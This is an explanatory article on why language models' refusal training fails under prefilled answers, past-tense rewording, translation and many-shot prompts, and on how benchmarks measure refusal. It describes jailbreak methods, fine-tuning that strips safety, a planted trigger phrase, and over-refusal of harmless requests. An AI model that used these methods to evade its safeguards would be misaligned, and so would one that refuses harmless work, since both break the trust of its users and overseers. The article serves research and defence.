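# Why language models' refusals fail on prefilled, reworded, translated and many-shot requests, and why refusal benchmarks missed it

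## How models learn to refuse and how refusal is scored

A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, refuses when it declines a request that its developer considers harmful. Developers train models to refuse before releasing them. They and outside researchers then measure refusal with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of harmful requests, by counting how often the model declines. Between 2023 and 2024, several research groups found that models with near-perfect scores often complied when the tester supplied the first words of the answer, put the request in the past tense, translated it into a language with little training text, or placed it after hundreds of examples of compliance. None of these changes alters the substance of the request. What refusal training does and what benchmarks count explain why the changes affected the models' behavior but didn't show up in their scores.

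### From predicting text to declining requests

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write the probability of a whole answer as the product of these steps:

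p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A model usually picks each token with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls, so it can refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next.

A chat program joins the developer's hidden instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and the answer so far into one sequence of tokens, with marker tokens between them. The model predicts each new token from everything before it, so the opening words of its own answer influence what follows just as the user's words do. A refusal is therefore a run of tokens that has become probable in certain contexts, not a check that runs before the answer starts. Many developers also put separate filters around the model.

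The first stage of training produces a base model, which only predicts text. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) describes this stage as cutting a text at some point and having the model predict the next token, over an enormous corpus that comes largely from the Internet. Nothing in this stage teaches the model to refuse. Developers then use further training, for which there are three standard methods, to turn the base model into an aligned model that is helpful and refuses harmful requests.

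Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to make the answers in a set of written examples more probable. It minimizes a loss, which *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives as the sum, over all examples, of −log p(answer | system prompt, user message). To teach refusal, the developer pairs harmful requests with polite refusals and mixes in harmless requests with proper answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the combined loss as α times the loss on the harmful requests plus (1 − α) times the loss on the harmless ones. With α at 1, a model could reach a very low loss by refusing everything.

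Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's preferences instead of written answers. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, which for a harmful request is normally the refusal. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the chat model then learns to produce answers with a high predicted reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how much the two models' probability distributions differ, to keep the chat model from changing too much. Direct preference optimization solves the same problem without a reward model, using supervised learning with a loss computed on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers. According to Peláez-González and colleagues, it remains uncertain which of the two methods yields safer models.

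Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, get a variant of this training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained o1 and o3. Supervised examples first taught the models to consult a written policy in their reasoning, and reinforcement learning then rewarded correct decisions to refuse or comply. The reasoning text seems to determine much of the decision. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) compares repeated answers to the same harmful prompt. When the researchers held the reasoning fixed in an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average spread of the answers' harmfulness scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.212 to 0.108.

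All of these methods train a model with examples or rewards, and the model can lower its loss by using any cue that separates the refused requests from the answered ones, including cues unrelated to harm. Xue and colleagues tested this by having a language model remove the harmful part of harmful training requests, which left innocent questions such as how to retrieve documents from an office filing cabinet legally. A version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed refused 3.6% of these questions. After supervised refusal training with α at 0.2, it refused 71.4% of them, and 45.4% when the researchers had paraphrased them until they only loosely resembled the originals. In another run, its compliance rate on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, fell from 84.55% to zero, but it also refused 95.75% of the school mathematics problems in GSM-8K. Refusing harmless requests because they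 resemble harmful ones is called over-refusal. A benchmark made up only of harmful requests doesn't measure it, and would have given that model a perfect score.

The same dependence on wording can also let a request through. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for the same technical details about pyrotechnics in two different wordings, and it answered one in full and refused the other. Their remedy, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, bases the reward on the answer rather than the request. It multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so an unsafe answer gets a reward of zero however innocent the question sounded. In a controlled comparison, this made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left the safety of answers to openly malicious ones about the same.

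### From a request to a score

To test refusal, a tester sends the model each request on a list, with or without some modification, and collects the answers. A judge, which may be a person, a list of rules or another model, decides whether each answer counts as compliance. The attack success rate is the share of requests that the model complied with, according to the judge, within a stated number of attempts. If the tester sends each request once and unmodified, a refusal rate of 99% is the same result as an attack success rate of 1%.

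Five sets of requests recur in this literature.

- AdvBench comes from Zou and colleagues. Their paper describes 500 harmful instructions; the released set has 520, all written by a language model.
- HEx-PHI comes from Qi and colleagues, who collected 30 instructions in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.
- JailbreakBench, by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, has 100 harmful behaviors in ten categories, 55 of them new and the rest from earlier sets. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, which makes over-refusal visible.
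- HarmBench, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, has 510 behaviors, 400 in text and 110 that involve an image. Developers may tune on 100 of them and must leave the other 410 for testing.
- StrongREJECT, by Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, has 313 prompts in six categories. Its judge gives zero for a refusal and otherwise averages how specific and how convincing the answer is.

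Some of these lists have flaws, such as near-duplicate requests, but the choice of judge can change a result much more. The oldest automatic judge searches the answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the answer as compliance if it finds none. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and answers. The phrase search agreed with the experts 56% of the time and wrongly counted 64% of the answers they judged non-compliant as compliance. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B agreed with the experts about 90% of the time, close to the 95% agreement among the experts themselves.

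How much this matters depends on the input. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 AdvBench requests into low-resource languages (those with little training text) and tried them on three small open models. Phrase search gave an attack success rate of 96.0%, while a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions gave 2.7%. They read the final answers selected for one of the models and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English. The 96.0% is plainly an artifact, but the 2.7% may be too low because they did not validate the stricter judge for this setting.

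An attack's measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point to a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 tries per request and another scored 31% with one. Over 392 tries, a 1% chance of success becomes 98%. Nguyen and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B complied with none of their 50 unmodified requests when they asked once. When they asked 100 times, the stricter judge found at least one compliant answer for half of the requests, and an informal reading by hand gave 42%.

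Even a fairly accurate judge can give different scores to two models with the same compliance rate. The expected score is the true compliance rate times the judge's true positive rate, plus the non-compliance rate times its false positive rate, and both of the judge's rates can vary from model to model. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each comply half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but one system scores 60% and the other 46%.

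### What the score leaves open

Suppose that the judge is perfect and every request gets one attempt. The score then estimates an average over whatever distribution of prompts, D, the benchmark's authors drew from:

score = average, over prompts x drawn from D, of Pr(the model complies with x)

What a developer wants from refusal training is a different quantity. For every harmful request, and for every form that expresses it, the probability of compliance should be low:

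Pr(the model complies with e) ≤ ε, for every request r and every form e of r

Here ε is a small tolerance, and a form includes the language, the tense, the text before the request and any words already in place at the start of the answer. The first quantity is a mean over one collection of prompts, while the second is a bound on the worst case. If D contains only plain English questions, a larger sample from D makes the estimate of the mean more precise but gives no information about how the model handles requests in Welsh.

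A chatbot can score well on a refusal test and still fail when people word their requests differently. In an invented example, a library's chatbot must never reveal how a detective novel ends. Testers ask it "How does it end?" about 100 novels, and it gives away one ending, so it scores 99%. That score doesn't measure how often the chatbot gives away endings when readers ask in other ways.

| Form of the question | Endings revealed, out of 100 |
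|---|---|
| Plain English, present tense | 1 |
| Plain English, past tense | 55 |
| Welsh, present tense | 40 |
| At least one of the three | 70 |

A determined reader can get 70 of the 100 endings, and adding the other forms to the test may not reveal this. Suppose the testers copy everyday use, in which 98% of questions are in the plain form and 1% are in each of the others. The attack success rate is then 0.98 × 1% + 0.01 × 55% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 1.9%, so the chatbot still scores 98%. To expose the problem, the testers would have to report each form separately, or count a novel as safe only if no form of the question reveals its ending.

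Real models showed the same gap early on. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) took 32 harmful requests from the developers' safety testing and labeled the models' answers by hand. When the requests were unmodified, GPT-4 complied with 3% of them and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with none. The researchers also tried 28 methods of modifying the requests. For every request, each model complied with at least one modified version. Averages also hide inconsistency on harmless requests. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) introduces about 10,000 prompts, grouped into clusters of paraphrases, to detect models that accept one phrasing of a harmless request and reject a near-equivalent.

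### Two proposed causes

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails in this way. The first is competing objectives. Developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict, so that the model can refuse only by ignoring a harmless instruction or producing very improbable text. The aims conflict even during safety training, because the KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from where it started.

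They checked the idea with control experiments. GPT-4 complied with 22% of the 32 requests when told to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase, but with only 6% when told to begin with a neutral greeting. The extra instruction alone therefore explains little. The agreeable opening matters because a refusal rarely follows one in ordinary text. The numbers are small, about seven requests against two, and Claude v1.3 refused every request in both versions, so an agreeable opening does not make every model comply.

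The second cause is mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than any developer could write refusals for. The evidence came from requests encoded in Base64, a standard way of representing data as plain characters. In the main Base64 test, GPT-4 complied with 34% of requests, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear answers to 91% of the requests, mostly because it could not read the encoding.

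This is why Wei and colleagues doubted that scale would help. A larger model still has conflicting objectives, and it can handle more kinds of input, which safety training must then cover. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their evidence for the causes is indirect, because they could not inspect the training data of GPT-4 or Claude. For example, it is only a plausible guess that the safety data contained little or no Base64.

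The predictions are fairly clear for two of the failures that researchers documented afterwards. Mismatched generalization predicts trouble with translation, because a model picks up some Zulu, for example, in pretraining but may see no refusals in Zulu. Wei and colleagues list translation among their examples. Competing objectives predicts trouble with many-shot prompting, because hundreds of examples of compliance make the model's habit of continuing a pattern conflict with its training to refuse. Peláez-González and colleagues classify both failures the same way.

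Past-tense requests are harder to classify. Wei and colleagues count replacing sensitive words with synonyms as mismatched generalization, and a change of tense could count too, but the past tense is ordinary English and hardly rare in the training data. Peláez-González and colleagues put paraphrasing under a third cause, lack of robustness, meaning that refusal examples are too sparse even among familiar kinds of text, so a small change in wording can change whether the model refuses.

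The two accounts differ on prefilling, in which the tester fixes the opening words of the answer and lets the model continue. By Wei and colleagues' reasoning, prefilling is a case of competing objectives, because a refusal would be an improbable continuation. Peláez-González and colleagues classify it as mismatched generalization, because they think alignment covers the harmful request but not an answer already under way. Under a third explanation, shallow safety alignment, safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If the problem is missing examples, training on answers that start badly and turn into refusals should fix much of it, whereas a conflict between objectives should at least partly survive such training.

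## Prefilling: refusals that depend on the first few words

A tester prefills an answer by writing its opening words and letting the model continue. Developers also use prefilling for ordinary tasks. They can supply an opening bracket to get structured data, and the model will usually continue in that format. Prefilling works because a language model has no record of who wrote the tokens before the current one.

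Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, give a formal definition. Let x be the request and let ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ be k tokens that the tester has fixed. The model draws its first free token from the distribution

P(next token | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

and then continues as usual. The request and the model's parameters stay the same. The tester has only taken over the first k draws, which is where a refusal normally begins.

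Take again the invented library chatbot that must never reveal how a detective novel ends. Suppose that a reader asks for an ending, that the chatbot opens with an agreeable first token with probability 0.001, and that after this token it goes on to reveal the ending with probability 0.9. Ignoring all other routes, the probability of the full answer is

0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009

or about one in 1,100. A tester who asks about 100 novels, once each, will most likely see no endings and give the chatbot a perfect score. If the tester supplies the agreeable token, the factor of 0.001 drops out and the probability becomes 0.9, a thousand times higher.

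The example also shows how training can improve a score without changing much of the model. Suppose the agreeable opening had a probability of 0.5 before refusal training. Lowering it to 0.001 makes the full answer 500 times rarer, even if training leaves the 0.9 unchanged. This helps against users who can only ask questions, but not against someone who can write the first token.

### How far into the answer refusal training reaches

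Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examined whether real models resemble this example. They used HEx-PHI, which three of them had helped to build, and counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the top rating of 5. They mainly studied the base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B.

The aligned models began nearly all their refusals with the same few phrases. Llama 2 7B Chat began its responses to 96.1% of the instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

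The researchers also prefilled the start of a refusal in base models, which had no refusal training. Without the prefill, the Llama 2 base model produced harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The same opening lowered the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. "I apologize" alone left both models at about 14%, presumably because people who apologize often go on to help. A base model can finish a refusal because its training text contains many of them, and writers who start to decline rarely end up complying. Refusal training could therefore reduce harmful answers just by making a few opening words more probable, without changing the rest of the model.

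That experiment shows that the shortcut would work, but not that training takes it. For evidence on that, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base models one token at a time. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer y to each instruction x. At every position k in that answer, they computed the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

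KL at position k = Σ over tokens v of P_aligned(v | x, y before k) × log [ P_aligned(v | x, y before k) / P_base(v | x, y before k) ]

The divergence is zero where the two models make identical predictions. In both pairs, it was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5. Qi and colleagues named this pattern shallow safety alignment.

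Low divergence late in an answer could arise just because half a sentence restricts what can follow it, so two models may agree on the next word even if one of them would abandon the answer at the end of the sentence. Prefilling tests more directly whether a model will refuse after starting a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues fixed the first tokens of each harmful answer, left the system prompt empty and let Llama 2 7B Chat continue. The attack success rate rose from near zero without prefilling to 42.1% with 5 fixed tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

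Most of the damage thus comes from the first five tokens, only a few words. The curve then flattens, and even with 40 tokens of a harmful answer in place, the model did not produce a top-rated harmful answer for about 43% of the requests. "Shallow" is therefore a matter of degree, since some resistance survives past the opening.

The same explanation applies to attacks that don't prefill the answer. Zou and colleagues' method searches for a string of characters that makes an agreeable opening more likely when added after the request. This raises the 0.001 probability in the example, whereas prefilling bypasses it. Repeated sampling generates answers until one starts with the rare agreeable opening.

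Fine-tuning, or training an aligned model further on new examples, also mostly changes how its responses begin. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two parameter updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss and its gradient were largest at the first few tokens of the answers, and the model's predictions changed most there.

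They used this setting for what may be their best evidence that refusals depend on the opening tokens. They changed the fine-tuning loss to weight each token's gradient. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the model raises that token's probability above its original value, and a constant β sets how quickly it shrinks. With a large β on the first five tokens and a small one afterwards, training on the same 100 harmful examples produced an attack success rate of 4.6%, against 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. A small β at every position gave 86.2%, so nearly all of the reduction came from the large β on the first five tokens. A large β at every position gave 0.5%, but it also prevented the model from learning much. After training on the GSM-8K mathematics problems, the model's accuracy on them was 2.1%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

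This protection is useful to a company that runs fine-tuning for its customers, because the company chooses the loss. Someone who has downloaded the model can fine-tune it with a different loss.

### Why training changes mainly the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to gaps in refusal training. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the answers, and nobody naturally writes half a harmful answer followed by a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward depends on answers that the model itself produces, and once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening. In the library example, the agreeable token would appear about once in 1,000 sampled answers, so training would have very few chances to penalize what follows it.

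Two later papers look for a cause in the gradients, which determine how much each token changes the model during training. Bach and colleagues argue that the gradient weakens over the course of the answer, partly because later predictions depend on a longer context, which dilutes it. They add that early tokens influence every prediction after them, so the parameters that shape those tokens receive gradient from many terms of the loss, whereas a late token contributes only to its own term.

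This argument doesn't fully explain why safety training in particular is shallow. Pretraining uses the same token-by-token loss, yet base models learn to predict words deep in a text very well. Transformers, the standard design for language models, also use the same parameters at every position, so the end of an answer has no separate parameters that training could neglect. Position may matter, but something about refusals or refusal data must matter too.

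*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that after the first few words of a refusal, the base model can already predict the rest, so there is little left to learn. The loss on one token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score has size 1 − p. That size is 0.99 for an unexpected opening word with p = 0.01, but only 0.01 for a later word with p = 0.99.

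They prove this under an assumption they call autoregressive consistency. For any small number ε, there is a position in the answer after which the base model gives every actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. After that position, the squared derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the scores sum to less than 2ε. A constant C limits how strongly the parameters can affect the scores, so the gradient of the late predictions is smaller than C√(2ε). At each update, the small gradient hardly changes the late predictions, so they stay nearly as certain as before and the next gradient is also small.

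How far this holds depends mostly on ε, and Lyu and colleagues' own measurements are a problem for the strict version of the assumption. They computed the probabilities that the Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B base models gave to the actual next tokens of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probabilities rose sharply after the opening, as predicted, but settled at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings are equally good, and present the data as support for a weaker form of the assumption.

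The theorem is uninformative at that level. It gives an upper bound of 2ε on a sum of squares that can never exceed 0.25, so the bound is useful only when ε is below 0.125, which means a next-token probability above 87.5%. By the simple derivative, a token with p = 0.5 still gives about half of the largest possible signal. A refusal may also have hundreds of late tokens and only a few early ones. The late tokens' gradients could partly cancel, but the measured probabilities don't show that they are negligible.

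The theorem also requires updates to be smaller when there are more of them, so it covers only training that moves the parameters a limited total distance. It applies to supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, but not to reinforcement learning on sampled answers.

The theorem also doesn't fully explain why refusals fail under prefilling. Supervised refusal training contains no harmful openings. Even if the late tokens of a refusal produced large gradients, they would train the model to continue refusals, and it would still get no practice in breaking off a harmful answer. The gradient argument applies more directly to direct preference optimization, which does include harmful answers as the rejected half of each pair. The gradient work makes it plausible that models learn less from late tokens than from early ones. Qi and colleagues' explanation, that the training data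 lack examples of recovery, is simpler and can be tested by adding such examples.

### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues added such examples, which they call safety recovery examples. Each one combines a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. The model learns to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. A harmless equivalent for the library chatbot would be an answer that reads "The murderer turns out to be the I can't reveal how the novel ends." Neither human writers nor the model's own sampling would supply this answer, because it breaks off mid-sentence and makes no sense as prose.

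The training objective adds these examples to ordinary ones:

loss = α × average of [−log P(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + (1 − α) × average of [−log P(y′ | x′)]

Here x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the original model's answer to it. Training on these pairs discourages the model from changing its behavior on normal requests. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2 and used 256 harmful requests. They set k to zero in half of the draws, which gives a plain refusal, and to a random number from 1 to 100 in the other half. They could not repeat Meta's safety training from the beginning, so they applied their own training to the finished Llama 2 7B Chat.

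| Test on Llama 2 7B Chat | Attack success rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 prefilled tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 prefilled tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

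MaliciousInstruct is another set of harmful instructions. For the sampling test, the researchers tried many settings on each request and counted the worst answer. The training examples did not resemble the attacks that involve no prefilling, so the improvement on those tests supports the claim that these attacks partly share a cause with prefilling. However, the optimized suffixes kept about half of their success on HEx-PHI.

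After the training, the KL divergence from the base model rose over the later tokens of harmful answers, as intended. General ability fell only slightly. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. AlpacaEval does not focus on harmless requests that look harmful, so this result does not show whether over-refusal increased.

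Attack success fell from 57.0% to 4.5% after training on a few hundred examples, which suggests that the failure came mainly from missing training examples rather than competing objectives. A retest by Lyu and colleagues suggests that the model's tendency to keep its text consistent still plays some part. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat in three ways and measured attack success on HEx-PHI, with the harmful text placed either at the start of the answer or at a random point inside a refusal.

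| Further training | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from harmful text inside a refusal | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training on recovery examples helps, but training on more ordinary refusals does not. The benefit shrinks as the harmful text gets longer or moves to a position the training did not cover. Lyu and colleagues always used 50 harmful tokens in their version of the recovery training, whereas Qi and colleagues varied the length up to 100, so the 20.9% may overstate how quickly the original method fails.

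The last row shows results for Lyu and colleagues' own remedy. For each training example, they try 32 places in a refusal where harmful text could appear. They pick the place where the model is most likely to continue the harmful text rather than restart the refusal, and train it to refuse from there. This nearly closes the gap inside refusals but leaves long harmful openings about as effective as before. The model again does best on the kind of input it was trained on, as the ordinary refusal benchmarks in the previous section suggest.

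Bach and colleagues instead correct the model while it writes. At each step, their method runs the base model beside the aligned one, finds tokens that the base model scores higher than the aligned one does, and lowers those tokens' scores in proportion to the difference. With four prefilled tokens, this cut attack success on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most measures of general ability changed by no more than one or two percentage points. The result suggests that safety training still affects the model's predictions after the opening, since exaggerating the difference between the two models is enough to restore refusals. Running a second model at every step takes a lot of compute, so Bach and colleagues also developed a way to train the correction into the model.

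Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, instead use a reward model to adjust all the tokens of an answer together. They argue that a bad opening then need not determine the rest, because the method does not choose tokens strictly from left to right.

Fine-tuning can still weaken the repaired model's refusals. When Qi and colleagues trained their repaired Llama 2 model on the 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate rose to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model. The repair helped, but a model that answers more than half of harmful requests offers little protection. When they trained in a hidden trigger, a phrase that switches refusal off, the rate with the trigger present was 80.0% for the repaired model and 90.9% for the original. The repair held up much better under harmless fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals by accident.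 After training on Samsum, a set of summarization tasks, the repaired model had a rate of 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original.

### Making the early decision explicit

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Davis, and Microsoft Research, proposes using the shallowness of refusals instead of removing it. It argues that if a short opening determines the rest of a response, developers should put an explicit safety decision there. The model first writes a brief assessment of what the user wants, then a label such as "comply" or "refuse", and then its reply.

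The label makes training simple, because a program can read it. Ma and colleagues trained their model on conversations they generated from requests already known to be harmful or harmless. In one version, which needs no judge model, the model earned a reward of 1 if its label in the final turn matched the known answer and some reply followed, and 0 otherwise. In another, a judge model scored the reply, and the model had a third option of steering the conversation somewhere safe.

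They tested the method on conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average share of safe replies across five benchmarks rose from 59.9% to 90.4% with the label reward and 92.9% with the judge. For Qwen3 8B, it rose from 46.1% to 93.4% with the label reward and 87.6% with the judge. Telling the models to use the label version of the new format, without training them, raised the share to only 66.3% for Llama and 71.8% for Qwen. Removing the decision line from the format hurt results more than any other change they tried.

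Over-refusal rose considerably. On XSTest, which measures it, the rate for the Llama model trained with the label reward rose from 10.0% to 20.4%. On the harder XSB set, Llama's rate rose from 30.0% to 54.4% and Qwen's from 15.6% to 56.8%. Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest, which is hard to reconcile with both models refusing more than half of the harmless prompts in XSB.

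The KL divergence in their models follows a different pattern from Llama 2's. They compared each trained model with the same model before the new training, both using the new format. The divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. Safety training therefore still acts early, but over a longer passage than a stock refusal phrase.

In the experiment most relevant to prefilling, Ma and colleagues overwrote the model's decision. The reply became more or less safe in line with the new label, and a forced "refuse" produced a safe reply every time, even before training. They take this as proof that the decision controls the reply. It also implies that anyone who can write the start of the answer may be able to write the decision. The researchers report that training makes the reply itself more resistant as well, so a changed label may not fully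 determine whether the reply is safe. Still, the design fits best where users cannot write into the model's answer. Recovery training is meant for the opposite case, in which the answer's opening is already unsafe.

### Open-weight models and Claude's interface

Whether users can write part of a model's answer depends on how the company distributes the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where they control every token and can switch off external filters. Refusal then depends almost entirely on the model's training.

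Struppek and colleagues at the research institute FAR.AI tested how well that training holds up in 50 open-weight models from six providers. They used 23 prefilling strategies and 179 plainly harmful requests from a set called ClearHarm. Each strategy had five variants, making 115 attempts per request, and the comparison without prefilling also used 115. Two judge models scored the answers, and an answer counted only if both rated it as strong help with the harmful request.

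Every model was vulnerable. At least one strategy worked on close to 100% of requests for five of six large recent models, and on 75% for the sixth, Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The best single strategy for each of the other five succeeded on between 74% and more than 90% of requests. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family.

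Some of this is due more to the number of attempts than to prefilling. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests at least once in 115 tries without a prefix, so prefilling could add at most 17 percentage points. Kimi K2 Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused far more consistently without a prefix, and prefilling made a much larger difference for them.

The reasoning models partly resisted prefilling. The best general strategy against Qwen3-Next Thinking worked on only about 32% of requests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B was also fairly robust when the researchers prefilled its reasoning. It usually explained why it could not help and then refused, and all the strategies together succeeded on 25% of requests. But prefixes adapted to Qwen3-Next Thinking raised the success rate against it to as much as 83.8%, and a different configuration raised the rate against GPT-OSS to at least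 99%.

Several of these models produced the harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer, which Struppek and colleagues counted as a success for the attack. That is reasonable for a model on the user's own computer, where the reasoning is visible, but it would overstate the risk in a product that hides the reasoning. Automatic judges scored the responses, and a manual check found few errors. Nobody verified that the harmful instructions would work. The tests date from February 2026 and do not cover later models.

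A company that keeps its model on its own servers can stop accepting prefilled answers. Anthropic used to offer prefilling to developers as a way to steer Claude, and Qi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that people could misuse it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for February 5, 2026 state, without giving a reason, that Claude Opus 4.6 does not support prefilling. The *Model Migration Guide* for developers states that prefilled requests return an error on both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an unofficial guide, *Claude Opus 4.7*, reports the same for Opus 4.7.

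This stops anyone who relied on prefilling, but it does not show that the models refuse more deeply. In the library example, a reader who can no longer supply the first token again has a 0.0009 chance per attempt of learning the ending, but the chance that the chatbot reveals it after an agreeable start is still 0.9. Any other method that makes such a start likely would exploit the same weakness. To show that refusal had become deeper, a developer would have to prefill its own model internally and publish how often the model returns to refusing, because outside researchers can no longer measure this through the interface.

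## Past tense and other rewordings of the same request

Prefilling works only for someone who can write the start of the model's answer, but anyone who uses a chatbot can reword a request. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that a small grammatical change often got past refusal training. They turned harmful requests into questions about how people had done the same thing in the past. To use a harmless example, "How do I bake sourdough?" would become "How did people bake sourdough?"

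### The past-tense study

The researchers started from the 100 harmful behaviors in JailbreakBench and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write up to 20 past-tense versions of each. The attack succeeded on a behavior if at least one version led to a harmful answer. GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and a rule-based check each scored the answers. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the future tense. The table gives the attack success rates according to GPT-4.

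| Model | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 59% | 74% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 39% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 94% | 98% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 45% | 84% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 56% | 78% |

Repeated attempts account for part of the increase. The past tense worked on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o on the first attempt, and the other 19 versions added 31 percentage points. The measured rate also depends on the judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the past-tense rate was 65% for GPT-4o, 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9% for Llama 3 8B, but past-tense requests still succeeded more often than direct ones on every model. Llama 3 8B also had the help of a system prompt telling it to avoid harmful content,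 while the other models ran with their default prompts.

### Why the past works better than the future

The rewriting changes more than the tense. An instruction becomes a question, and the question is about what people in general did, not about what the user wants to do. If the future-tense versions share these changes, they show how much the past tense itself adds. (The paper's appendix leaves some doubt about how closely the two sets match, because it prints the past-tense instructions again where the future-tense ones should be.)

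How much the past tense itself matters differs between models. For GPT-4o, the future tense raised attack success from 1% to 61%, a gain of 60 points, compared with 87 for the past tense. Most of GPT-4o's failure therefore comes from the other changes to the request and the repeated attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted nearly all the future-tense versions but failed on about half of the past-tense ones, so the past tense itself caused most of its failures.

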